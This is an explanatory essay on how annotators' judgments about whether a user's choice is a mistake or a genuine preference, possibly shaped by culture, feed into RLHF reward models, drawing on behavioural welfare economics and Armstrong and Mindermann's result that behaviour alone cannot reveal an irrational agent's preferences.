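# How culture affects whether annotators see a mistake or a genuine preference, and what that does to reward models

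## How judgments about people enter a reward model

A reward model is a program that assigns a score to a piece of text, usually an AI system's answer to a request. To build one, developers show people, called annotators, two or more answers to the same request, record which ones they prefer, and fit the model so that its scores agree with those choices. They then use the scores to train a second model, the assistant that the public uses. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

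Annotators often compare answers to a user who has described a decision and wants help with it. They can hardly choose between the answers without forming some view of whether the decision is a genuine preference, which the user would stand by, or a mistake, which fails to serve what the user wants because of a slip, a false belief, a bias or a lapse of will. Psychologists have found that people in different societies explain behaviour differently, though the differences are more complicated than a contrast between East and West. If annotators differ in the same way, a developer's choice of annotators could change which answers a reward model scores highly, and so how an assistant treats its users. No published study appears to have traced this whole process. Researchers have measured some of the steps, and the others are inferred.

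For example, an adult turns down a job they had said they wanted, because their parents object, and asks an assistant for help writing the refusal. An annotator has to choose between two responses. Response A helps the person reconsider, and contains a few questions about what they want and a draft note asking the employer for more time. Response B helps them refuse, with a short, courteous letter. Both are well written, and neither contains a falsehood.

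### From a choice to a score

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, annotators rank a language model's possible outputs. Where several annotators have ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They then fit a reward model to the resulting rankings. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

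Annotators can rank responses in several ways. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys the public documents behind six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI gave each annotator four to nine responses to rank, then split each ranking into pairs. Anthropic's annotators, in the same year, chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Both methods produce pairs in which one response is marked as better than the other.

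To turn pairs into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the request, r(x, A) is the score of response A to that request, and σ converts any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both leaves these probabilities unchanged.

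Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. For each comparison, the developer computes −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), which is close to zero when the winner scores far higher and large when the loser scores far higher. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average of this quantity. If many people judged one pair and a share p of them chose A, the best-fitting gap between A's score and the other response's score would be ln(p / (1 − p)).

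Real datasets rarely hold that many labels for one pair, and they do not need to. The reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a single number, and it applies the patterns in its data to requests that no annotator has read. Developers want this because nobody could label every possible answer. But if annotators tend to read cases about parents and jobs in one way, that habit could also affect how the model scores answers to a different user who is dropping out of a degree or moving home to look after a relative.

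This process discards the annotators' reasons. If their choices on a pair split evenly, they may all have found it hard, or half may have been sure of A and half sure of B. The formula gives a gap of zero in both cases. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, makes the wider point that one number has to reflect tone, length and honesty, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and even the layout of the rating screen.

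The layout of the scale affects whether annotators can record doubt. An annotator who thinks the right answer to the refused job depends on facts missing from the request might want to record a tie. Lambert describes a five-point scale that allows ties and the eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which makes annotators choose a side. Even when annotators can record doubt, developers may discard it. OpenAI dropped ties in 2022, and Anthropic kept only comparisons where the annotator had expressed more than the weakest preference, as Chalkidis reports. Confident judgments about the user are therefore more likely than hesitant ones to reach the training data.

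In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its starting point, so they maximise roughly the average of r(x, y) minus β times the drift, where y is an answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. If answers like A earn higher scores on requests like the one about the refused job, the finished assistant will lean towards urging people to reconsider. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, which is called direct preference optimization. Coyne argues that nearly all of his analysis of annotators' judgments carries over to this method, because it uses the same choices.

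### Where a judgment of "mistake" comes in

Judgments about people enter a reward model most obviously through the annotator's reading of the person in the text. An annotator who sees an adult caving in to pressure has a reason to choose A, while one who thinks the parents' approval is part of what this adult wants has a reason to choose B. But the label doesn't show which reading the annotator had. An annotator might believe the refusal is a mistake and still choose B, because the user asked for a letter and is entitled to one. Another might choose A only because it looks more thorough. A count of As and Bs is therefore a poor measure of how annotators explain the behaviour, even though their explanations influence their choices.

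Developers' stated aims either don't settle the matter or conflict. Chalkidis quotes OpenAI's researchers in 2022 as wanting a model to follow instructions "but also infer intention", while Google's team wrote that Gemini 1.5 should "not make assumptions about user intent". The first aim gives some support to A and the second to B. Anthropic's researchers in 2022 mostly let their workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Priorities can also change within a project. OpenAI told its annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

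A developer can also ask annotators for the judgment directly. Before ranking responses, InstructGPT's annotators answered questions about each one, including whether it gave harmful advice and whether it expressed a moral judgment. On the refused job, an annotator who thinks the user is making a mistake could mark B as harmful advice, while one who thinks the decision is the user's own could mark A as moralising. Of the labels in Chalkidis's survey, these come closest to marking error explicitly, but none of the questions he lists is about whether the user would regret the choice. He also found no sign that OpenAI made special use of these answers in training, so they may have had little influence on the scores. If a developer added a label for regret, annotators' judgments about it would enter the reward model more directly.

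Developers make the remaining judgment when a label looks odd and they have to decide whether the annotator slipped or saw the case differently. One common check compares annotators' choices with "gold" labels, which the designers fix in advance. Suppose the gold label for the refused job is B and a few annotators keep choosing A. Coyne argues that the right response depends on which of three roles the annotators have. If their job is to extend the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for, the designers may overrule them freely. If they supply evidence about what a community believes, their choices are data, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. If they hold some authority of their own, as a representative panel might, overruling them sets aside a decision that was partly theirs to make. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has such authority, which in his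 account requires a random or representative group and a developer who has consented to be bound.

Companies have rarely said which role they want annotators to play, but their hiring gives hints. In 2022, OpenAI screened applicants partly by how well their rankings and their flags on sensitive content matched those of its own researchers. This could exclude applicants with an unusual reading of the refused job before they labelled any training data. Anthropic did not filter its workers by agreement that same year.

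### Who annotates now

The best public descriptions of annotator pools are four years old. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, of whom three quarters were under 35 and nine in ten had a degree. Anthropic's workers all lived in the United States, and 68% were white. The companies have published almost no such details for later models, though Anthropic confirms in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it pays workers through outside platforms to select preferred outputs.

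Labour-market data partly show who AI trainers are. Cunningham (2026), in *Teaching AI to think*, reports figures from Deel, an international hiring platform. By the end of 2025, more than 70,000 people were working as AI trainers for over 600 organisations. Of these, 58% worked in the United States, 7.2% in India, 4.6% in the Philippines, 2.1% in Canada and 1.7% in Kenya, and about a quarter worked elsewhere. Some 30% earned between $15 and $20 an hour, while 6% earned $100 or more, including American physicians.

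Deel's figures come from the firm that published them, and they probably undercount the cheapest work, which often runs through other channels. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), for example, *Data Work in Egypt* (2026)

 describes how technology companies in the north outsource annotation to people who pick up small tasks on platforms such as Appen and Clickworker. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, found Kenyan workers still doing underpaid training and moderation work. AFP (2025) put the number of people worldwide who feed data into AI models in the millions. Many of them outline objects in images or sort text and never compare two answers, so the figure says little about how many people supply preference labels.

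bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the better-paid annotators. Many employers also restrict where applicants can live. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 open roles on 5 December 2026. About 96% were remote, but only 18% were open to applicants worldwide.

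Ordinary users also do some of the judging. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT users choose between two responses, and presume that OpenAI trains reward models on these choices.

### How far AI feedback has replaced people

Developers increasingly have a language model compare answers. They write principles, sometimes called a constitution, and prompt the model to produce or judge answers by them. Chalkidis concludes from Meta's and Alibaba's documents that most alignment data is now synthetic, meaning generated by models. This data includes example answers as well as comparisons, so the conclusion does not establish what share of preference labels comes from models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain in recent documents how they use human-collected data, and Chalkidis leaves open whether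 they use any for some models.

Annotators are easiest to replace where a computer can check the answer. Lambert gives the example of mathematics, where a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one without asking for an annotator's opinion. A computer can't check the answer in the refused job comparison. A model can still choose between A and B, but its choice will depend on the principles someone wrote for it and on the human text and ratings in its training data. Using a model therefore moves the judgment about mistakes into those principles and data, where it is harder to trace.

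Models may be poor substitutes for people when the subject is human error. Sarah Gumpinger, who builds an AI feedback system for professional education, told Cunningham that AI-written sample answers were too predictable even when her team asked for a student's typical mistakes. The team hires people to write them instead, sometimes 25 to 50 for one exercise. This is one practitioner's experience in a field with fairly clear standards.

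### What "culture" means here

Culture here means the habits of interpretation that people learn from those around them, such as how much weight they think an adult should give to parents' wishes when making a decision, or when they see a change of mind as weakness. These habits vary within a country, and people in different countries can share them. Researchers compare countries largely because a person's country is easy to record.

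Two recent annotation projects show how rough the substitution is. In *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, three nationals of each country labelled that country's comments. All three Indian annotators were students in their twenties, so a gap between the Indian and Kenyan labels could come from age, schooling or the quirks of three people as easily as from nationality. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several Asian countries, divided its twelve Indian annotators into Tamil, Hindi and Indian English groups. This is better than treating India as one unit, but four people still represent each group. The project also used paid workers in some countries and volunteers in others, so differences between countries may partly reflect recruitment.

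Paid annotators differ from the general population of their country. They tend to be young and educated, and they work to written guidelines that they may lose their jobs for not following. A finding about how Kenyans in general explain behaviour may therefore not hold for Kenyans who label data for an American company.

Annotators from different countries do not necessarily disagree. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments by having ten people per scenario choose the preferable of two actions. People chose the action that displayed a given trait at consistent rates across the recorded nationalities, ages and genders. Groups that match on average can still disagree about a particular kind of case, such as a parent's objection, and choosing the better action is a different task from explaining why somebody took the worse one. Still,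 given this result, anyone who claims that nationality predicts how an annotator will read the refused job needs evidence for it.

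## What separates a mistake from a genuine preference

An annotator who thinks refusing the job is a mistake could mean several things. The user might have misread the salary in the offer. They might be giving too much weight to last night's argument with their parents, or they might believe they should take the job but lack the nerve to say so. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

### Four kinds of mistake

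A slip is an action that departs from what the person meant to do, such as clicking "decline" instead of "accept". The psychologist James Reason used "mistake" only for actions that go to plan when the plan is inadequate. Here the word covers both, but his distinction is useful because slips are easier to recognise. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason says faulty plans can go unnoticed for long periods and be "a matter of debate" even after someone detects them.

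A person acting on a false belief does what they meant to do but has the facts wrong. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, gives the example of a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who chooses a worse dessert over a mince pie because she wrongly thinks mince pies contain meat. But a false belief does not always produce a mistake. The economist Douglas Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, imagines Norma choosing between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas. She has made a mistake if she likes apples more than pears, but if she likes pears more, she has made the right choice for the wrong reason.

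A systematic bias pushes many people's choices in the same direction for a reason unrelated to what they want. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and then said what they would sell it for. Both groups could leave with the same things, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Owning a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, so one of these values is wrong, but the experiment does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. The error is easier to identify when confusing tariffs lead people to overpay for identical electricity. Infante and colleagues accept that as a mistake because everyone can rank the tariffs by price.

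In a lapse of will, a person acts against their own judgment of what is best. Later regret is weaker evidence of this than it seems. *'On the Econ within'* (2016), a reply by the same three economists to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, describes Joe, who cares about his health but also believes in small pleasures and spontaneity. He buys cake in a cafeteria that displays it prominently, and regrets it later in front of the mirror. If he had brought too little money for cake and had to eat fruit, he might have regretted that while still in the cafeteria. His regret shows that his judgment changed, but not which judgment was sound. A judgment the person holds while acting would be better evidence, as when a user writes that they know they should take the job but can't face the argument at home.

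### Behaviour that only looks like a mistake

An unusual taste can look like an error to someone who doesn't share it. Bernheim separates direct judgments, about what a person cares about for its own sake, from indirect judgments about how to get it. For example, Norma makes a direct judgment in liking bananas and an indirect one when she chooses the yellow box to get them. He argues that researchers have found many faulty indirect judgments, but that no economic research shows that anyone likes something "too much". An observer who says so is disagreeing with the person about what makes a good life. Bernheim is also wary of explanations that no behaviour could contradict. An economist might claim that Norman, who never orders salad, really prefers it but is always stopped by habit. If Norman would not choose salad in any setting, Bernheim sees no reason to believe in the hidden preference.

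People also form wants when they have to choose. Bernheim describes being worried about money, pleased by a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, with no overall sense of well-being until someone asks about it. He then has to weigh these things, and the weights may depend on what he happens to notice. The user with the job offer may never have considered how much their parents' approval mattered to them until the offer came. In that case, the refusal contradicted no earlier preference. They might weigh things differently next week without having been wrong either time, and the same can be true of an annotator's choice between A and B.

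Compliance with duty or pressure is harder to classify because it covers several states of mind. A user who turns down a job because they think adults should listen to their parents, and who wants to live that way, is acting on a genuine preference even if the job would have left them better off. A user whose parents threaten to stop paying a sibling's school fees may be choosing sensibly between bad options. Their refusal shows that they value the fees more than the job, but they may still want the job, and advice about the threat might help them more than either A or B. The refusal would be a mistake if the user believed an empty threat, or if they thought the job was worth a family row and then lost their nerve.

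### Three prices for chocolate

In *Three anchorings*, AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong describes three cases in which changing one detail changes the price people offer for chocolates. In the number case, people think of the last two digits of their social security number, say whether they would pay that amount, and then name the price they would actually pay. The digits influence that price, an effect known as anchoring. In the rudeness case, one seller has ordinary manners and another is very rude. In the taste case, one batch is delicious and the other disgusting. Armstrong has not run the last two experiments, but he predicts that people would pay less to the rude seller and for the disgusting chocolates.

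He expects almost everyone to call the effect of the number a bias, almost nobody to call taste one, and people to disagree about rudeness.

The definitions above agree about both the number and taste. Nobody wants to pay prices that resemble their social security number, and most people would presumably disown the influence if they learned of it. That influence is a systematic bias, but as with the mugs, finding it doesn't show what the chocolates are worth to the buyer. Taste is a large part of why people buy chocolates, so paying less for disgusting ones expresses a genuine preference.

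Rudeness is a disputed case because people can disagree about what the buyer wants from the purchase. If the buyer wants only chocolates, irritation with the seller has distorted their view of the goods. If they also care about being treated with respect, or about who gets their money, they have a reason to offer a lower price and would stand by it. Bernheim discusses the same difficulty in economics, where an analyst has to decide which details are part of the thing chosen and which are only the "frame", the conditions of the choice that don't affect the person's well-being. He suggests asking people what they care about, or checking whether the detail confuses them. But he also finds it most practical to assume that people don't care about the experience of choosing, because otherwise an analyst can learn little from their choices about what someone else should choose for them. An economist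 who applied that assumption to the chocolates would treat the seller's manners as irrelevant, even if the buyers cared about them.

An AI system can't work out from behaviour alone what people want and how irrational they are, and Armstrong uses these cases to suggest where it could get the missing information. If people mostly agree about when others are being irrational, he reasons, they probably have similar models of one another, which an AI system could use. He cites no survey showing that people agree, and does not discuss whether people in different countries would argue over the same cases.

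### Character and circumstances are a separate question

Whether a choice is a mistake is a separate question from what caused it. Psychologists call a judgment about the cause of someone's behaviour an attribution. A dispositional attribution explains the behaviour by the person's character, traits or attitudes, and a situational attribution explains it by circumstances, roles or pressure from others. A choice explained in either way can be a mistake or a genuine preference.

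| | Genuine preference | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Dispositional** | Someone who loves solitude turns down a job in a crowded office | A careless person sends a letter of refusal to the wrong employer |
| **Situational** | Someone willingly moves home because a sick parent needs care | An American visitor to London looks left, as at home, and steps in front of a bus |

In Bernheim's example, many people used to American roads could do what the visitor did, so the unfamiliar traffic explains the behaviour better than the visitor's character does. Yet nobody supposes that the visitor wanted to be hit.

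In the refused job example, "their parents put pressure on them" is a situational attribution, and "they have always been cautious" is a dispositional one. An annotator could give either explanation and judge the refusal to be a mistake or a genuine preference. So if researchers find that one group of annotators explains behaviour by circumstances more often than another, they can't tell from this whether it sees more or fewer mistakes. They also need to know whether the annotators regard giving way to other people as a failure. Infante and colleagues report that Hausman lists conformity among the flaws that distort people's preferences, alongside overconfidence, inattention and addiction. An annotator who shares his view could judge a refusal made under parental pressure to be a mistake, while one who thinks that sensible adults listen to their parents could judge it to be a genuine preference.

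### Working out what someone would have chosen

Some behavioural economists try to separate mistakes from preferences by a method that Hausman calls preference purification. They identify the errors behind a person's choices, work out what the person would have chosen without those errors, and judge the person's welfare by these reconstructed, or "latent", preferences. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. These conditions roughly rule out slips, false beliefs, biases and lapses of will.

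Infante and colleagues examine a version that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky medical outcomes, and the patient's answers don't fit together. A puzzle about money, known as the Allais paradox, shows how answers about risk can conflict. It offers people two choices:

- **Choice 1:** $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
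- **Choice 2:** an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million.

Many people take the certain $500,000 in Choice 1 and the chance of $2.5 million in Choice 2. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, forbids this combination. It values an option by multiplying the worth of each outcome, written u, by its probability and adding up the results. If winning nothing has a worth of zero, the advantage of the $500,000 option over the other is the same in both choices:

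0.11 × u($500,000) − 0.10 × u($2,500,000)

This number can't be positive in Choice 1 and negative in Choice 2. Bleichrodt and his co-authors explain such answers with prospect theory, a model in which people act as if they replaced each probability p with a "decision weight" w(p). A patient can give both answers if w(1.00) − w(0.99) exceeds w(0.11) − w(0.10) by enough, which is plausible because losing certainty feels more serious than going from an 11% chance to a 10% chance. To purify the patient's preferences, they estimate the weights from the survey, replace each w(p) with p, and remove the extra weight the patient gives to losses. They then calculate which treatment ranks higher under the corrected preferences.

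### The rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues ask where the error in the Allais choices is supposed to be. The experimenter tells people the probabilities, and someone who has just heard that an outcome has a 1% chance would presumably say so if asked. People choose *as if* they believed the wrong probabilities, but that doesn't show that they believe them, or that they tried to calculate expected utility and failed.

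Their wider objection is that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who use purification don't believe this literally, but they need the inner agent to have preferences that rank the options in question and stay the same when irrelevant details change. Psychology provides no evidence that people can form such preferences.

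*Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* (Sugden, 2015) discusses an experiment in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they were hungry when they chose. Sugden's explanation is that hunger draws attention to how filling and tasty a chocolate bar is, and away from the advantages of an apple. The same process produces both choices, so calling one pattern of attention correct and the other an error adds nothing to the explanation.

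Economists might answer that a preference can be real even if psychologists don't need it to explain behaviour. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit according to which one the cafeteria displays more prominently, and then remove all his errors. The result is "SuperReasoner", who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how each snack would affect his health and enjoyment, and he may still find neither better overall. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, and removing Joe's errors would reveal no settled preference for either.

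### Finding mistakes without hidden preferences

Hausman replied that the method needs no inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, Hausman argued, that is enough to show that health matters more to him than sweets. A strong objection is that Joe's views change between the cafeteria and the mirror, and nobody can say which view is right. *The econ within or the econ above* offers a more careful defence, which defines purified preferences by whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than by any process of reasoning inside them. This removes the inner agent, but Joe could make his attitudes consistent by caring less about either cake or his waistline.

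Bernheim has the best reply, because he drops the assumption that a true preference must already exist. He calls a choice a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, in a way that conflicts with the information available to them, and would choose another available option if they understood correctly. An economist can look for evidence of both conditions without knowing the person's true preferences, for example by asking Norma what she thinks is in the boxes and then letting her look.

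Bernheim lets the remaining choices stand even when they conflict. He ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the lower one when the higher one is available. If the price someone puts on an object varies between $3 and $5 depending on how the question is asked, and no misunderstanding explains this, he concludes that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to them and doesn't try to narrow the range.

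Thoma accepts much of Sugden's case against purification but argues that Bernheim's approach survives it. On her account, people have underlying desires, such as for health, good taste or low cost, and often rank the options only when they have to choose. A choice can therefore serve someone's desires badly even if they had no hidden ranking. Where the desires are too vague to rank the options, there is no further preference to recover. She admits that correcting how people pursue their ends is still paternalism, and that anyone who defers to people about their ends needs a reason not to defer to them about the means. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms, while Sugden (2021) maintains that most work in the field still relies on an inner rational agent.

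By Bernheim's test, an annotator who calls refusing the job a mistake should be able to name something the user has misunderstood, and have reason to think the user would take the job without that misunderstanding. The request gives no evidence of either. The user said earlier that they wanted the job, but people can change their minds without misunderstanding anything.

The test is less helpful with lapses of will, since a person can fully understand their options and still act against their own judgment. Bernheim counts some choices by addicts as mistakes, because drugs make the brain exaggerate the link between certain cues and rewards. He does not extend this to everyone who puts the present ahead of the future, a tendency economists often call "present bias" when they judge people's welfare by their long-run plans. Bernheim points out that many cultures value living in the moment, and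 wonders whether these economists are "successful workaholics believing that everyone else ought to be more like them". An annotator who marks down an answer for helping a user spend their savings on a wedding could be making the same kind of judgment.

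## Why behaviour alone cannot separate the two

An annotator who can't tell from one request whether refusing the job is a mistake might want a longer record of the user's behaviour. A longer record usually helps in everyday life, but only because people already have ideas about what others want and how they go wrong. Without those ideas, even a complete record of someone's behaviour fits any account of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in a mathematical model in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), and argued that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

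### Two buyers who make the same offers

In an example similar to one Armstrong has used, a buyer watches a wheel spin and then says how much they would pay for a bar of chocolate. They offer £1 if the wheel stops at 0 and £3 if it stops at 4. At least two kinds of buyer would behave this way.

The anchored buyer thinks the bar is worth £2 and wants to offer that, but seeing the number n on the wheel shifts the offer halfway towards n. The offer is therefore (2 + n)/2, which is £1 when n is 0 and £3 when n is 4.

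The matching buyer makes no errors. They also think the bar is worth £2, but they enjoy naming a price close to a number, n, that they have just heard. They care equally about staying close to £2 and staying close to n. Their dissatisfaction with an offer of x pounds could be (x − 2)² + (x − n)², which is smallest when x is halfway between 2 and n. So they offer (2 + n)/2 as well.

The two formulas agree for every n, so an observer can't tell which buyer this is, however many times they spin the wheel. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to help, because hiding the wheel would free the anchored buyer from an influence they would disown but take away something the matching buyer enjoys.

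The observer might instead let the buyer set the wheel. The matching buyer would set it to 2, which satisfies both of their wants. An anchored buyer who is unaware of the bias has no reason to favour any number and might pick one at random. A random pick seems to rule out the matching explanation, but the observer can keep it by supposing that this buyer also enjoys setting wheels at random. That sounds contrived, and nearly everyone would say the buyer is anchored, because people have firm ideas about what others care about. Those ideas did not come from the buyer's offers.

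### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how well the action serves what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and includes the person's reasoning as well as their biases and lapses. Together they produce the policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation:

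p(R) = π

The anchored buyer has a simple R, which favours an offer of £2, and a faulty p. The matching buyer has a more complicated R and a faultless p. Both pairs produce the same policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair compatible with a policy if it produces that policy.

They assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, which is far more than any annotator knows. Under this assumption, further observation cannot help, because the observer can already predict everything the person will do. The observer still has to choose among the compatible pairs.

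Theorem 1 has two parts. First, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. Second, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function leads it to produce that policy. This follows directly from what it means for a planner to be able to produce a policy. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only those planners that could never produce it. The user who refused the job might want it more than anything else, if their planner makes them refuse regardless of what they want.

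An assistant that guesses wrong could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm by regret, the gap between what the assistant achieves for the person and the most it could have achieved. They borrow a 2017 result from Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, the observer can't exclude that one. In a review published by NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, one reviewer found little new in this part and thought the argument about simplicity was the main contribution.

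Some ambiguity remains even when the person plans perfectly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that an expert's behaviour fixes their reward function only up to a "potential", an amount that depends on the situation but not the action. For example, an observer could move some of the reward for reaching a destination to the steps along the way without changing which route is best. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that watching a perfect planner in enough different environments can resolve such ambiguities, but they show that this may not help when the planner is unknown, because the planner can explain behaviour in a new environment as easily as the reward function can.

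### Three explanations that fit anyone

Theorem 1 matters more because some of the unwanted explanations are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three short ones that fit any policy, which they call degenerate pairs.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the refused job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, (p_π, 0) | Follows the policy whatever the reward | Zero for every action | The user wants nothing, and refuses anyway |
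| Greedy planner, (p_g, R_π) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The user wants to refuse, as they want everything they do |
| Anti-greedy planner, (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The user wants to do anything except refuse |

All three predict the person's behaviour perfectly. Under the greedy planner the person never makes a mistake, while under the anti-greedy planner every action is a mistake. An assistant that assumed the anti-greedy planner would try to stop the person from doing anything they chose.

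Economists who infer what people want from their choices face a version of the greedy pair. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an analyst can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward fits the data perfectly and makes the person's behaviour optimal, but it only restates what they did.

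### Why simplicity does not help

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on the programming language, so they assume a reasonable one, in which a few basic operations need little code. These include applying a planner to a reward function, reversing the sign of both, and turning a policy into a reward for following it.

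Their argument starts from the simplest compatible pair. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the policy, and a little more code turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If these steps add at most c to the length of the program, the program for each degenerate pair is at most c longer than the one for the simplest pair (Proposition 7). Simplicity therefore gives little reason to reject the degenerate pairs.

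Proposition 8 concerns explanations that people would find sensible. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the reward function before using it, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. An observer who had found the right account of a person could therefore reverse both the planner and the reward function and get an account of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the exact opposite. In *bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, Armstrong calls this swap the most compact illustration of why simplicity fails. The 2017 paper sketches an argument in an appendix that the method still fails when a program's running time is counted as well as its length.

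Armstrong and Mindermann prove these propositions, given the assumption about the language, but they only conjecture (Conjecture 9) that a reasonable account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones. They cannot prove this because by "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgments about rationality, which nobody has formally defined. They argue that a reasonable account has to contain a lot of detail about errors, such as why anchoring seems to affect offers for chocolate more than offers for wine. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more briefly that people's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour does. The buyer's offers, for instance, do not show whether the buyer is anchored or matching. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked, without success, for a simple way to infer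 wants from behaviour.

The conjecture could be false. Human behaviour is very complicated, so showing that a reasonable account of it is complicated does not show that a shorter one exists. Perhaps people have wants and pursue them with flawed planning, as common sense supposes, and the shortest program for their behaviour has to represent both, in which case the reasonable pair would be about as short as the degenerate ones. One NIPS reviewer thought that a similar assumption in the submitted draft lacked support, though the authors' reply persuaded them. But even if the conjecture is false, Proposition 8 still means that we cannot use simplicity to choose between the reasonable account and its reverse.

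A sceptic could also object that the argument proves too much. A physicist could "explain" every event in history with an empty universe and a law that lists the events, and nobody thinks this discredits Occam's razor in physics. The cases differ because predicting every event would achieve much of what physics sets out to do, whereas an assistant that could predict everything a person does would still not know which of those actions to help with.

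In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined giving an AI system unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system could imitate the person perfectly, but doing better would require identifying which parts of the person's behaviour to discard. Researchers usually choose the model that predicts most accurately, and a perfectly accurate model would repeat all the person's mistakes.

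### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

To choose between pairs that produce the same behaviour, an observer must assume something about what counts as rational or as a real want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and the observer cannot learn it by watching people. Anyone who judges that a person has made a mistake relies on such assumptions. Together they form a theory of irrationality, an account of when and how people fail to act on what they want, though few people could write theirs down.

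In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong gives as an example the assumption that people's stated regrets are accurate. He also argues that rationality is mainly a theory about what should *not* matter. Nobody thinks he is irrational for preferring cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because the time of day is a good reason for the change. A number on a wheel seems a bad reason to change a preference. Logic forbids contradictory preferences in the same situation, but someone still has to decide which differences between situations are relevant. A reader commenting on the essay applies this to "money pumps", sequences of trades in which a person with inconsistent preferences loses money. Economists use them to show that such preferences are irrational, but the loss shows this only if the person doesn't enjoy making the trades.

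Normative assumptions can also concern what happens inside a person's head. Armstrong imagines a buyer whose mind has two components. A modeller picks out the details that seem relevant and passes them to an assessor, which sets a price. If the chocolate has nuts, the modeller passes this on, and the price rises from £1 to £3. If the buyer has just seen a high number, the modeller passes on only the question about the chocolate, but the number affects the assessor by another route, and the price again rises to £3. Armstrong then assumes that details the modeller passes on reflect preferences, while influences that bypass it are biases, so the liking for nuts counts as a preference and the effect of the number as a bias.

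He also describes a buyer with the reverse arrangement, whose modeller passes the number on and leaves out the nuts. This buyer makes the same offers, but under the rule the nuts now count as the bias. So facts about how people think could separate two people who behave alike, provided the observer also makes assumptions about what those facts mean. An annotator reading a request has no facts about how the user thinks.

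### Do people agree about one another?

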